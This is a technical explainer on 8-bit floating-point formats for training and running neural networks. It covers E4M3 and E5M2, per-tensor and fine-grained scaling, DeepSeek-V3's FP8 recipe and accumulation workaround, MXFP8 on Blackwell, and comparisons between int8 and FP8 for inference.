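# FP8 training and inference: 8-bit floating-point formats from Hopper to DeepSeek-V3

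## The two 8-bit formats and how numbers are scaled to fit them

FP8 stores numbers in 8 bits for the arithmetic inside neural networks. It has two formats, E4M3 and E5M2, which NVIDIA, Arm and Intel proposed together in 2022. The H100, a GPU from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, supports both. Before FP8, developers trained most large language models in BF16, a 16-bit format that remains the usual baseline. An H100 can multiply matrices about twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, and it moves half as many bytes. But FP8 is less precise. E4M3 has only 126 positive values, so every E4M3 number in a multiplication has to be one of them, the negative of one, or zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its DeepSeek-V3 model with FP8 in 2024, and developers also use FP8 to run trained models.

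### Where the arithmetic goes

A neural network consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Running the network means multiplying the weights by activations, the intermediate values that the network computes from its input. Training adds a backward pass that computes gradients, which measure how much the model's error would change with a small change in each weight or activation. Weights, activations and gradients are all stored in large arrays called tensors.

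A linear layer, the most common kind, computes Y = XW, where X holds the activations for a batch of tokens (word fragments) and W holds the weights. If each row of X has k entries, each entry of Y takes k multiplications and about as many additions, and in a large model k is in the thousands. Later entry-by-entry steps on Y, such as applying a nonlinear function, take only a few operations per entry. The backward pass needs two more matrix multiplications of the same size, one for the gradients of the weights and one for the gradients that go to the preceding layer.

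In *Training and inference of large language models using 8-bit floating point*, Perez, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute more than 99.9% of the compute in each decoder layer (the repeating unit) of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to linear layers. That figure looks too high. A rule of thumb in Ericsson's *the state of fp8 training* (2025) puts the compute for attention, the step that relates tokens to one another, at T/(8D) of the compute for the other matrix multiplications, where T is the number of tokens in the text and D is the model's width. For this model, with T around 4,096 and D equal to 8,192, that is about 6%. Matrix multiplication still accounts for nearly all the compute, since attention is itself largely matrix multiplication, although FP8 training usually leaves attention in 16 bits.

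Using fewer bits speeds up both arithmetic and memory transfers. Circuits that multiply 8-bit numbers are smaller and draw less power, so a chip can do more multiplications at once. Each tensor also takes half the memory and half the time to fetch as it would in a 16-bit format. NVIDIA's product page lists the H100 SXM, the server version of the chip, at 1,979 teraFLOPS in BF16 and 3,958 in FP8, where one teraFLOPS is a trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. These figures assume sparsity, a feature that doubles the rate for matrices with zeros in a prescribed pattern. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet, the rates are half as high without it. The dense peak rates are therefore about 989 teraFLOPS in BF16 and 1,979 in FP8, close to the preliminary estimates of 1,000 and 2,000 that NVIDIA (2022) announced. Because 1,979 is both the sparse BF16 rate and the dense FP8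 rate, it is easy to misread a rate by a factor of two.

The H100's memory delivers 3.35 terabytes per second, or about 1.7 trillion BF16 numbers or 3.35 trillion FP8 numbers. FP8 also doubles the arithmetic rate, so the chip can perform about 590 operations for each number it fetches in either format. If the arithmetic rate had doubled but the numbers had stayed at 16 bits, the Tensor Cores, the chip's fast matrix units, would be idle more often for lack of data.

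### Sign, exponent and mantissa

Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation in base 2. One bit gives the sign, the exponent bits give a power of two, and the mantissa bits give a position between that power of two and the next. In the notation of Blake, Orr and Luschi (2023), in *Unit Scaling*, lightly simplified:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(e − bias) × (1 + m / 2^M)

Here e and m are the whole numbers encoded by the exponent and mantissa bits, M is the number of mantissa bits, and the bias is a fixed offset that allows negative exponents. E4M3 has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, while E5M2 has 5 exponent bits and 2 mantissa bits. A sign bit brings each format to 8 bits.

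For example, 0.35 is 1.4 × 2^−2. E4M3 has three mantissa bits, which divide the interval from 1 to 2 into eighths. The closest available value to 1.4 is 1.375, so E4M3 stores 0.34375, an error of 1.8%. The stored bits are 0 0101 011, where the exponent field of 5 minus the bias of 7 gives −2, and the mantissa field adds three eighths to 1. E5M2 has two mantissa bits, which divide the same interval into quarters. The closest value is 1.5, so E5M2 stores 0.375, an error of 7.1%. BF16 has seven mantissa bits, and its error is about 0.1%.

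The idea of 8-bit training was not new in 2022: Wang and colleagues (2018) had trained image classifiers with a 5-bit exponent, and Mellempudi and colleagues (2019) had extended the approach to translation. Sun and colleagues (2019) then paired a 4-bit with a 5-bit exponent, and Noune and colleagues (2022) widened the range by reserving a single bit pattern for special values. The definitions that NVIDIA, Arm and Intel settled on come from *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) by Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues:

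| | E4M3 | E5M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent bias | 7 | 15 |
| Largest value | 448 | 57,344 |
| Smallest value with full precision | 2^−6 (0.0156) | 2^−14 (0.000061) |
| Smallest value above zero | 2^−9 (0.0020) | 2^−16 (0.000015) |
| Powers of two covered | 18 | 32 |
| Infinities | none | positive and negative |
| Mantissa patterns for NaN | 1 | 3 |
| Zeros | positive and negative | positive and negative |

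NaN stands for "not a number", the result of an invalid operation such as zero divided by zero. The subnormal numbers lie between the two "smallest" rows. They extend the range downwards but have fewer significant bits the smaller they get.

E5M2 follows IEEE 754, the general standard for floating-point numbers, which reserves the whole top exponent for infinities and NaN. In E4M3, that rule would reserve eight of the 128 magnitudes and leave a maximum of 240. Micikevicius and colleagues kept one of the eight patterns for NaN and used the other seven for ordinary numbers, from 256 to 448 in steps of 32. They could have added 480 by keeping only one encoding each for zero and NaN, but that would have broken the symmetry between positive and negative numbers, which some software relies on to sort floating-point values with integer instructions. In E5M2, the same change would have added only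 three magnitudes to a format that already covers 32 powers of two.

Doing without infinities changes how overflow is handled. In training with FP16, the other common 16-bit format, software checks for infinities or NaNs, and if it finds one, it skips the weight update and reduces the scale. Micikevicius and colleagues rejected this approach for FP8 because the format's narrow range would cause too many skipped updates. Instead, a value above the maximum saturates, meaning it becomes the maximum.

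The two formats trade off two kinds of error, which Blake and colleagues call rounding error, when a value falls between two representable numbers, and clipping error, when it falls outside the range. According to NVIDIA's *Using FP8 and FP4 with Transformer Engine*, weights and activations typically need more precision, which favours E4M3, while gradients need more range and tolerate coarse rounding better, which favours E5M2. However, Micikevicius and colleagues found that some networks train with only one of the formats and others need both. The choice also depends on how many values share a scaling factor. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025) reports that E4M3 matches BF16 in models of up to 8 billion parameters when each small block of values has its own scaling factor.

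### Scaling a tensor

Even when a tensor's values span a range narrow enough for E4M3, they can be too small or too large for the format to represent. Suppose the largest activation in a layer is 0.014 and many others are near 0.0006. The smallest positive E4M3 value is about 0.002, so the activations near 0.0006 round to zero. BF16 has 8 exponent bits and can represent values this small.

The remedy is per-tensor scaling, which multiplies a whole tensor by a single scaling factor before the conversion. The steps below follow NVIDIA's *FP8 Current Scaling*, with the multiplication added:

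1. Find the largest magnitude in the tensor, which NVIDIA calls amax. In the example it is 0.014.
2. Multiply every value by the format's maximum divided by amax. For E4M3 the factor is 448 / 0.014 = 32,000, which turns 0.014 into 448 and 0.0006 into 19.2.
3. Cast each result to the nearest FP8 value. Between 16 and 32, E4M3 moves in steps of 2, so 19.2 becomes 20.
4. Multiply the matrices, adding up the products in a wider format.
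5. Unscale the output by dividing it by the scaling factors of both input tensors.

The activation of 0.0006 thus enters the multiplication as 20 / 32,000, or 0.000625. That is 4% off, which is a good deal better than zero. Unscaling is cheap because a common factor comes out of a sum: if s is the factor for the activations x and t the factor for the weights w, then

Σ (s·x_i)(t·w_i) = s·t · Σ x_i·w_i

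so that one correction serves for an entire sum of thousands of products.

When a tensor is scaled so that its largest value is 448, E4M3 keeps its full three mantissa bits for values down to about 1/29,000 of the largest, and it rounds to zero anything below about 1/460,000. For E5M2, the corresponding fractions are roughly one in 940 million and one in 7.5 billion, so the extra exponent bit gives gradients a much wider range. An outlier, meaning a value far larger than the others that share its scaling factor, therefore does no harm until it is so large that it pushes the small values in the tensor towards zero.

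FP16 training usually needs only one scaling factor for the whole model. Developers multiply the loss (the error that training minimises) by a constant, which scales all the gradients by the same amount. According to NVIDIA, this fails in FP8 because the range is wide enough for any particular tensor but not for all of them at once. In a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, Micikevicius and colleagues found that no single shift of the range preserved accuracy once they had also converted the residual connections (which carry activations past a layer unchanged) to FP8.

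Perez and colleagues, at the chip maker Graphcore, allow only powers of two as scaling factors, so scaling changes the exponent but not the mantissa. In training they also divide the factor by eight, because they add up products in FP16. The FP16 maximum is barely higher than E5M2's, so gradients scaled up to the E5M2 limit could overflow the sum.

The term "FP8 training" is somewhat misleading, since usually only the inputs to matrix multiplications are in FP8. Ericsson notes that normalisation, the loss, the optimizer's calculations and a master copy of the weights normally stay in 16 or 32 bits. The master copy is needed because neighbouring E4M3 values lie about 7% to 12% apart, while one training step may change a weight by far less than that, and simple rounding would erase the change.

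### Transformer Engine and delayed scaling

On the H100, Transformer Engine handles this bookkeeping. NVIDIA's *Transformer Engine documentation* describes it as a library for accelerating transformers, the architecture behind current language models. By default, it uses E4M3 in the forward pass and E5M2 for gradients in the backward pass. The Tensor Cores accept any combination of the two formats as inputs, which is necessary because the backward pass multiplies E5M2 gradients by E4M3 weights and activations.

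The chip can't find amax, the largest absolute value in a tensor, until it has computed the whole tensor. It therefore has to read the tensor once to find amax and again to scale and cast the values. Memory reads, rather than arithmetic, limit the speed of this operation, so the second pass reduces the gains from FP8.

Delayed scaling avoids the extra pass by predicting amax from earlier training steps. The library keeps a history of past maxima for each tensor and by default uses the largest of the last 1,024, according to NVIDIA's *FP8 Delayed Scaling*. Because the scaling factor is known in advance, the chip can cast values and record the new maximum in the same pass. An early version of the library looked back only one step by default, according to NVIDIA's *Common API*.

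If a tensor suddenly grows beyond anything in its history, delayed scaling causes the excess values to saturate. A single outlier can also keep the scaling factor low for up to 1,024 steps, during which small numbers may underflow to zero. NVIDIA's *Per-Tensor and Per-Block Scaling Strategies for Effective FP8 Training* warns that delayed scaling assumes fairly stable distributions and that outliers in the history can destabilise large training runs.

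NVIDIA's guidance on computing the scaling factor from the present tensor is inconsistent. *Using FP8 and FP4 with Transformer Engine* calls this "infeasible" in practice because of the overhead. That was evidently too strong, since the library now offers the method as current scaling. An NVIDIA comparison rates both current and delayed scaling "High" for speedup, and rates numerical stability "Good" for current scaling and "Moderate" for delayed scaling.

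### The 2022 training experiments

To test whether networks still learn properly under such coarse rounding, Micikevicius and colleagues trained 23 models twice, once in a 16-bit format and once with FP8 inputs to the matrix multiplications and convolutions (a related operation in image models). They kept the architecture, weight initialisation and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) the same in both runs, because FP8 would be much less appealing if the hyperparameters had to be retuned for each model.

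For language models they report perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for which lower is better. The GPT models came out as follows:

| Parameters | 16-bit | FP8 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 19.14 | 19.24 | 0.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 10.62 | 10.66 | 0.4% |
| 5 billion | 8.94 | 8.98 | 0.4% |
| 22 billion | 7.21 | 7.24 | 0.4% |
| 175 billion | 6.65 | 6.68 | 0.5% |

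The 175-billion-parameter models are compared at 75% of training because the BF16 run had not finished when the paper appeared. The FP8 run had finished, and its loss curve looked normal. Micikevicius and colleagues attribute the differences between FP8 and the baseline, in both language and image models, to variation between runs that start from different random weights. They make one exception among the 13 image classifiers, MobileNet v2, whose accuracy fell from 71.65% to 71.04%.

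The difference in any one model may well be noise, but FP8 did worse than the 16-bit baseline in 21 of the 23 models, all but ResNet-50 and the larger Transformer-XL. If the differences were pure noise, equally likely to fall either way, a count this uneven would occur about once in 30,000 trials. It seems more likely that FP8 made the results slightly worse. In the GPT models, perplexity was about half a percent higher with FP8, and the gap showed no sign of growing from 126 million to 175 billion parameters. By comparison, going from 5 to 22 billion parameters lowered perplexity by 19%.

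The main limitation of these experiments is that they simulated FP8. Micikevicius and colleagues rounded each input tensor to values that FP8 can represent, converted it back to FP16 or BF16, and did the arithmetic in that format. They did this because different chips may implement FP8 arithmetic differently, and emulating it in software would have been far too slow for the large models. The experiments therefore tested the effect of rounding the inputs but not the effect of accumulation, the adding up of thousands of products inside a real FP8 matrix unit. DeepSeek later found that accumulation on Hopper chips was less precise than it needed. The simulation also could not measure any speedup. The paper leaves the rule for choosing scaling factors out of its scope, so its results are not evidence for delayed scaling in particular.

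## How DeepSeek-V3 was trained in FP8

### Why per-tensor scaling was not enough

The 2022 experiments only simulated FP8. *FP8-LM* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested it on real hardware by training GPT models with 7, 13 and 175 billion parameters on H100s at Microsoft. It used per-tensor scaling and, unlike Transformer Engine, also stored gradients and part of the optimizer's data in 8 bits. This cut the memory for master weights, gradients and optimizer data from 16 bytes per parameter to 6. The loss curves nearly matched those of BF16 models. The average score on nine standard benchmarks fell slightly, from 58.4 to 58.0 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 61.0 to 60.4 for the 13-billion-parameter one.

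These runs were short. The two smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens and the largest on 40 billion, while DeepSeek-V3 later trained on 14.8 trillion. Some failures appear only in longer runs. Fishman and colleagues (2024) found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained in FP8 began to diverge after 200 billion tokens, meaning that its loss rose and did not recover. They traced the problem to outliers from SwiGLU, a nonlinear function common in current language models.

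*To FP8 and Back Again* (Lee, Bae and colleagues, 2024) cites this result in arguing that FP8 is worthwhile only if it lowers the cost of training. To do that, FP8 must need about as many training steps as BF16 and must not cause many more failed runs, because each failure wastes the GPU time spent since the last saved checkpoint. A developer also can't tell whether an FP8 run is doing as well as BF16 without paying for a BF16 run too.

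Lee and colleagues ran their own tests with the software from *FP8-LM* in its mildest setting. A Llama model with 120 million parameters matched BF16 on FineWeb-Edu, a carefully filtered dataset. A GPT-2 model of about the same size did worse than BF16 on OpenWebText, and the gap remained even after six times as many steps. They suggest that FP8 may work well only on clean data, but the models also had different architectures, which could instead explain the results.

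They also simulated formats between BF16 and FP8 by deleting mantissa bits. With 3 or 4 mantissa bits, a 7-billion-parameter model diverged within 5,000 steps, even though the formats kept all 8 of BF16's exponent bits. E4M3 also has 3 mantissa bits, but the simulation was harsher than FP8 training normally is, because it cut off the extra bits instead of rounding, and did this to the outputs of each multiplication as well as the inputs. Micikevicius and colleagues, who rounded only the inputs, had no such failures.

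Lee and colleagues conclude that earlier FP8 schemes had not proved economical. They take DeepSeek-V3 as confirmation, arguing that DeepSeek would not have needed to write its own matrix-multiplication code if the existing schemes had been stable enough. Their argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that per-tensor scaling can't work. According to *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8*, NVIDIA later used per-tensor scaling to train its Nemotron-H models, although it had to keep a few layers in 16 bits.

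The main weakness of per-tensor scaling is its sensitivity to outliers. Suppose that the largest value in a tensor is 1,000. The scaling factor is then 448 / 1,000 = 0.448, which turns 0.011 into 0.0049. E4M3 moves in steps of 0.00195 at this size, so the nearest available value is 0.0059, and unscaling gives 0.0131. If the same number instead belongs to a small group whose largest value is 0.02, the scaling factor is 22,400 and the number keeps nearly all of its accuracy:

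| Original value | Result when the largest value is 1,000 | Result when the largest value is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | 0.0131 (19% error) | 0.0107 (2.6% error) |
| 0.001 | 0 (100% error) | 0.00098 (1.8% error) |

An outlier only harms the values that share its scaling factor, so smaller groups limit the damage.

### Fine-grained scaling

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. It has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a variant of the H100 with slower links between GPUs. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) states that no earlier open-source large model had used FP8 for training.

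DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a method that relies on fine-grained scaling. Activations get one scaling factor per 1×128 tile, which holds 128 neighbouring values from a single token. The model is 7,168 values wide, so each token's activations have 56 scaling factors. Weights get one factor per 128×128 block. DeepSeek computes each factor from the current values instead of estimating it from earlier iterations, as delayed scaling does. A 32-bit factor shared by 128 activations adds only a quarter of a bit of storage per activation.

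Small groups do complicate the multiplication. One correction at the end is no longer enough, because each run of 128 products has its own pair of factors:

Σ x_i·w_i = Σ_g [ 1 / (s_g·t_g) ] · Σ_(i in g) (s_g·x_i)(t_g·w_i)

Here g runs over the groups, s_g is the scaling factor for the activations in group g, and t_g is the one for the weights. After every 128 products, the GPU therefore has to undo the scaling of the partial sum and add the result to a running total. Hopper's Tensor Cores can't do this by themselves, so DeepSeek had to write its own code.

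DeepSeek uses E4M3 for all tensors, including the gradients, for which earlier schemes used E5M2. It attributes this to its small scaling groups. The 128 values in a group share a scaling factor, which works like a shared exponent, so the format only has to cover the spread within the group. E4M3 has enough range for that, and DeepSeek preferred its extra mantissa bit to the wider range of E5M2.

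All three matrix multiplications of a linear layer run in FP8. The multiplication that computes the weight gradients takes FP8 inputs, so DeepSeek can store activations in FP8 between the forward and backward passes, which saves memory.

The weight gradients, however, are sums over tokens, and a scaling group has to run in the direction of the sum, so the backward pass needs the activations in 128×1 tiles, each holding the values of 128 tokens in one channel. The software has to read back the stored tiles, unscale them, transpose the matrix and convert it to FP8 again, which can add a second rounding error. The weights avoid this problem because their blocks are square and keep the same scaling groups when transposed. The activations that come out of attention are sensitive to rounding, so DeepSeek stores them in a 12-bit format with 5 exponent and 6 mantissa bits, and allows only powers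 of two as their scaling factors to avoid extra rounding.

Several parts of the model stay in BF16 or FP32, either because they are sensitive to rounding or because they cost little to compute:

- the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors
- the output head, which turns vectors into predictions
- the gating that chooses experts for each token
- normalization
- attention

DeepSeek kept the master weights and accumulated gradients in FP32, and the optimizer's running averages of the gradients and their squares in BF16. DeepSeek was more cautious than Peng and colleagues, who stored the gradient average in FP8 but found that a small model diverged when they stored both averages in FP8.

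FP8 also reduces traffic between GPUs. The experts are spread over many GPUs, and DeepSeek sends activations to them in FP8, which is half as much data as in BF16. The results come back in BF16 because they need more precision.

### The accumulation limit

Rounding the inputs introduces error, and so does adding up their products. A matrix multiplication sums thousands of products, and DeepSeek found that the H800's Tensor Cores did this with only about 14 bits of precision in FP8 mode, compared with 24 for FP32. The Tensor Core takes 32 products at a time, shifts them to line up with the largest, cuts off the bits that no longer fit, and adds the rest to a running total of the same limited precision.

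With 14 bits, a total between 4,096 and 8,192 can only change in steps of 0.5, so adding 0.4 to it changes nothing. In FP32 the steps would be about 0.0005. The losses grow with the length of the sum. In a preliminary test, DeepSeek-AI multiplied two random matrices with an inner dimension of 4,096, so each output entry was a sum of 4,096 products. The largest relative error was nearly 2%.

Zhao and colleagues give the figure as 13 bits, which is compatible with 14. They describe a 22-bit register with 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 13 mantissa bits. Floating-point formats don't store the 1 in front of the mantissa, so 13 stored bits give 14 significant bits, just as FP32 stores 23 and has 24.

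DeepSeek addresses this by moving the partial sum out of the Tensor Cores after every 128 products. The CUDA Cores, the GPU's slower general arithmetic units, then add it to a total in FP32. The Tensor Cores thus compute a sum of 4,096 products as 32 short sums in low precision. Fine-grained scaling already requires a stop every 128 products, so the CUDA Cores also undo the scaling at that point. According to DeepSeek-AI, 128 products is the shortest interval that improves precision significantly without much overhead. The H800 can reduce the delay by letting one group of threads multiply while another moves its results.

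Colfax Research's *DeepSeek-R1 and FP8 Mixed-Precision Training* points out that CUTLASS, NVIDIA's library of matrix-multiplication code, already offered a way to move the sums and used it by default for FP8 on Hopper. DeepSeek's contribution was to combine this with fine-grained scaling. It is unclear how much moving the sums mattered for the finished model, because the 2% error comes from a test on random matrices, and DeepSeek's training tests compare the whole recipe with BF16 without isolating the effect of accumulation.

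These workarounds take time, and DeepSeek asked chip makers for hardware that would make them unnecessary. It asked for Tensor Cores that accumulate more precisely and accept a scaling factor for each group. It also asked for GPUs that convert numbers to FP8 while loading them. A Hopper GPU reads 128 BF16 activations from memory, writes them back in FP8 and then reads them again, which moves 512 bytes. Converting them during the first read would move only 256. Finally, DeepSeek asked for a way to read a matrix from the chip's local memory in transposed form, which would simplify the change of tiles in the backward pass.

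### Tests against BF16

DeepSeek tested the recipe on two smaller mixture-of-experts models, training each in both FP8 and BF16. One had about 16 billion parameters and was trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had about 230 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 0.9 trillion. For both models, the FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss.

DeepSeek-AI considers this well within the normal randomness of training. But elsewhere in its report, it treats a difference of 0.22% (a loss of 2.253 instead of 2.258) as an advantage for one way of balancing the load between experts. So the tests rule out serious harm from FP8 but not a small drop in quality. At a loss of about 2, a 0.25% increase would raise perplexity by about half a percent, similar to the gap in the GPT models of Micikevicius and colleagues. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026)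 reports a similar gap in loss for another 16-billion-parameter model, with FP8 0.29% above BF16 after 160 billion tokens.

DeepSeek tried 128×128 blocks for all the tensors involved in computing activation gradients, because square blocks for activations and their gradients would have avoided the change of tiles in the backward pass. A 16-billion-parameter model trained this way for about 300 billion tokens diverged. DeepSeek suspects that the size of the gradients varies greatly from token to token. A square block covers 128 tokens, rather than the single token in a 1×128 tile, so one token with large gradients would set the scaling factor for all the others in the block.

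DeepSeek did not also train the full 671-billion-parameter model in BF16. Zhao and colleagues explain that full-scale comparisons would have cost too much, so DeepSeek tested each technique on small models, did a little tuning at large scale, and then combined them in a single run. That run had no irrecoverable loss spikes, and DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier checkpoint. The finished model performed about as well as the leading closed models of the time. This is good evidence that FP8 training can be stable for 14.8 trillion tokens, about eleven times as many as in DeepSeek's longest comparison. It does not show whether the model would have been slightly better if trained in BF16.

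### MXFP8

Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation after Hopper, supports fine-grained scaling in hardware. Its MXFP8 format follows a standard from the Open Compute Project, an industry group, and gives each block of 32 values a shared scale. The Tensor Cores apply the scales during multiplication, as DeepSeek had requested. Each scale is an 8-bit exponent, so it has to be a power of two. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) reports that the format uses 8.25 bits of storage per value. It also notes that the largest scaled value in a block can be as little as half the format's maximum, but this matters little given the range of E4M3.

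Software still has to choose the power of two, and the choice affects accuracy. Suppose the largest value in a block is 0.98. To map it exactly to 448, the GPU would have to multiply by about 457, and the nearest powers of two are 256 and 512. The rule in the original standard gives 512. Multiplying 0.98 by 512 gives 502, which saturates at 448. Dividing by 512 then gives 0.875, an error of 11%. Multiplying by 256 instead gives 251, which E4M3 rounds to 256, and dividing by 256 gives 1.0, an error of 2%.

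NVIDIA's researchers found that the standard's rule caused trouble in training a model with 843 million parameters, and that the safer choice fixed it. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* reports that, with the safer choice, an 8-billion-parameter model stayed within 0.5% of the perplexity of the same model trained in BF16 over 15 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about as many tokens but is much larger, and the researchers simulated MXFP8 on Hopper GPUs. They also confirmed DeepSeek's preference for E4M3, finding that using E5M2 for the gradients made perplexity substantially worse at 8 billion parameters.

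*Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (2025) found much more instability. Su, Kwun and colleagues trained nearly 1,000 language models, with about 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in BF16 and in simulated formats from the same family as MXFP8. The BF16 runs were stable, but in the low-precision formats the loss of some models shot up and never recovered. This happened mostly in larger models that trained for longer.

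Su and colleagues trace part of the problem to layer normalization weights, which tend to cluster tightly. In their example, the weights in a block all lie between 0.884 and 0.904. The original rule, which they used, rounds them all to 0.875 and so erases the differences between them. NVIDIA's rule would give the same result, because the nearest E4M3 values would then be 0.875 and 0.9375, and every weight in the example is closer to 0.875. When they made a change similar to NVIDIA's partway through training a small test network, the training still diverged.

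A more likely reason for the conflicting results is that the two groups converted different parts of the model. NVIDIA's recipe converts only the inputs to the linear layers inside the transformer blocks. Su and colleagues also converted the normalization weights and the multiplications inside attention, both of which DeepSeek had kept in higher precision. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against using MXFP8 everywhere than against either recipe. But the normalization weights can't be the whole explanation, since leaving them unconverted only delayed the divergence in the test network.

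Su and colleagues restored stability in their language models by either keeping the activations in BF16 or using MXFP8 only in the forward pass. With the E4M3 format, both changes gave losses close to BF16. But both would give up much of the benefit of FP8, because the fast FP8 arithmetic needs both inputs in low precision, and the forward pass contains only one of the three matrix multiplications.

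They also cite Lee and colleagues as finding that about 10% of FP8 runs failed while BF16 runs did not. This appears to be a mistake. In the experiment Lee and colleagues describe, 18 of 188 BF16 runs failed, while none of the 70 runs in TF32, a more precise format, did. So BF16, the usual baseline, is not perfectly stable either.

Blackwell doesn't remove all the overhead that DeepSeek complained about. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes the Allen Institute for AI's training software, which keeps two MXFP8 copies of each weight because the forward and backward passes need the values grouped in different directions. Together the copies take slightly more memory than one BF16 copy. The software also computes the experts' weight gradients in BF16 because MXFP8 was slower in tests. MXFP8 still raised training speed by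 about 21% in a short benchmark that didn't test model quality.

The PyTorch project and the cloud company Nebius trained a 16-billion-parameter model with DeepSeek-V3's architecture on Blackwell hardware, and the loss curves for MXFP8 and BF16 were virtually identical. But the comparison lasted only 1,500 steps, and the learning rate was set to rise gradually over the first 2,000, so the test ended before training reached its full learning rate. Su and colleagues saw the most instability in their test network at high learning rates.

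## Running trained models in FP8

A developer can produce a model that runs in FP8 by training it in 16 bits and converting it afterwards, which is called post-training quantization, or by training it in FP8 from the start, as DeepSeek did with V3. Training in 16 bits doesn't adapt the model to FP8's rounding, so the developer has to choose scaling factors and check how much accuracy the model loses in conversion. A model trained in FP8 has already adapted to rounded weights and activations, so it needs no conversion. Micikevicius and colleagues counted this as an advantage over int8, the usual 8-bit integer format, because int8 models generally started out in 16 or 32 bits and sometimes needed further training to recover their accuracy.

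### Int8 against FP8

In 2022, Micikevicius and colleagues also took five language models trained in 16 bits and converted the inputs of every matrix multiplication, including those inside attention, to either int8 or E4M3. They used one scaling factor per channel for weights and one per tensor for activations. BERT's F1 score measures how well its answers to reading questions overlap with the correct ones, so higher is better, whereas lower is better for perplexity.

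| Model | Measure | 16-bit | int8 | E4M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | F1 | 88.19 | 76.89 | 88.09 |
| BERT Large | F1 | 90.87 | 89.65 | 90.94 |
| GPT-3 126M | perplexity | 19.01 | 28.37 | 19.43 |
| GPT-3 1.3B | perplexity | 10.19 | 12.74 | 10.29 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | perplexity | 8.51 | 10.29 | 8.41 |

Int8 raised the perplexity of the largest model by 21%, while E4M3 stayed within about 2% of the 16-bit result on all five models. E4M3 was slightly better than 16 bits on two of them, presumably because of noise.

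The two formats differ in where they place their values. Int8 has 255 evenly spaced values, from −127 to 127, so the largest number in a tensor sets the step size for all the others. E4M3's values lie close together near zero and further apart as they grow, which keeps the rounding error roughly proportional to the number. Suppose a tensor contains the value 0.3:

| Largest value in the tensor | 0.3 in int8 | 0.3 in E4M3 |
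|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.299 (0.3% error) | 0.286 (4.8% error) |
| 100 | 0 (100% error) | 0.307 (2.3% error) |

Int8 is far more accurate than FP8 when there are no outliers, because it uses no bits for an exponent. An outlier of 100 puts the int8 steps 0.79 apart, so any value smaller than about 0.39 in magnitude rounds to zero.

Transformers do produce outliers. According to *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (van Baalen, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2023), they occur in a few layers and channels, and in the same channels for every input. They direct the next layer's attention to uninformative tokens such as full stops, which leaves the token being processed almost unchanged. Clipping the outliers therefore damages the model.

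Van Baalen and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm argue against FP8 for inference on phones and other small devices. They converted 17 networks, mostly for images, to int8 and FP8 without special tuning. DeepLabV3, which divides images into regions, lost 1.7 points of accuracy in int8 and 35 in FP8 with four exponent bits. BERT lost 12 points in int8 and 0.3 in FP8. Their results support their conclusion that int8 is more accurate on networks with few outliers, but across all 17 networks, FP8 did better on nine and int8 on eight.

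After further training with the rounding switched on, int8 beat FP8 on four of six networks, because networks can learn to do without most of their outliers. In van Baalen and colleagues' table, FP8 with four exponent bits still has the highest score for BERT, 83.91 against 83.26 for int8, although they write that this format is never the best after such training.

Van Baalen and colleagues also argue that FP8 needs more circuitry. A chip can add integer products directly to a running total, and 27 bits are enough to add 4,096 of them exactly. Floating-point products have different exponents, so the chip has to align them first. By counting logic gates, they estimate that an FP8 multiply-add unit needs 53% more gates than an int8 unit if it accumulates in 16 bits, and 183% more if it accumulates in 32. That means roughly 1.5 to 2.8 times the area and power. They describe this as FP8 being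 50% to 180% less efficient, though efficiency can't fall by more than 100%. The difference matters a great deal to someone designing a phone chip, but less to someone renting H100s, for which NVIDIA lists the same peak rate in int8 and FP8.

A larger comparison later that year favoured FP8. Shen, Mellempudi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Post-Training Quantization with FP8 Formats*, converted 75 networks and counted a conversion as successful if the score fell by no more than 1% from the FP32 baseline. E4M3 passed on 92.64% of the workloads and int8 on 65.87%. The gap was widest for language models, where E4M3 passed on 96% and int8 on 68%. The int8 results already included SmoothQuant, one of the remedies van Baalen and colleagues suggest, which shifts some of the outliers' size from the activations to the weights.

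Int8 still scored higher in some cases. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the 176-billion-parameter Bloom model scored 69.0% in int8 and 67.6% in E4M3. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 71.6% in int8 and 79.1% in E4M3, which matched its FP32 score. Shen and colleagues did not train the models further after conversion, and int8 gains most from that extra training. Neither group was neutral. Most of Shen's group worked at Intel, which had co-proposed FP8, and Qualcomm offers its own software for integer quantization.

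E4M3 looks like the safer choice for a large language model on a data-centre GPU, particularly if the developer doesn't want to train the model further. Qualcomm's case is stronger for image networks on small devices. Fine-grained scaling probably narrows the gap between the formats because it limits the damage from outliers.

### Memory and generation speed

DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take about 1,342 GB in BF16, at two bytes each, and 671 GB in FP8. A server with eight H200s, Hopper GPUs with 141 GB of memory each, has 1,128 GB, so the FP8 model fits on one server but the BF16 model needs two. Eight H100s have only 640 GB, which is too little even for the FP8 model.

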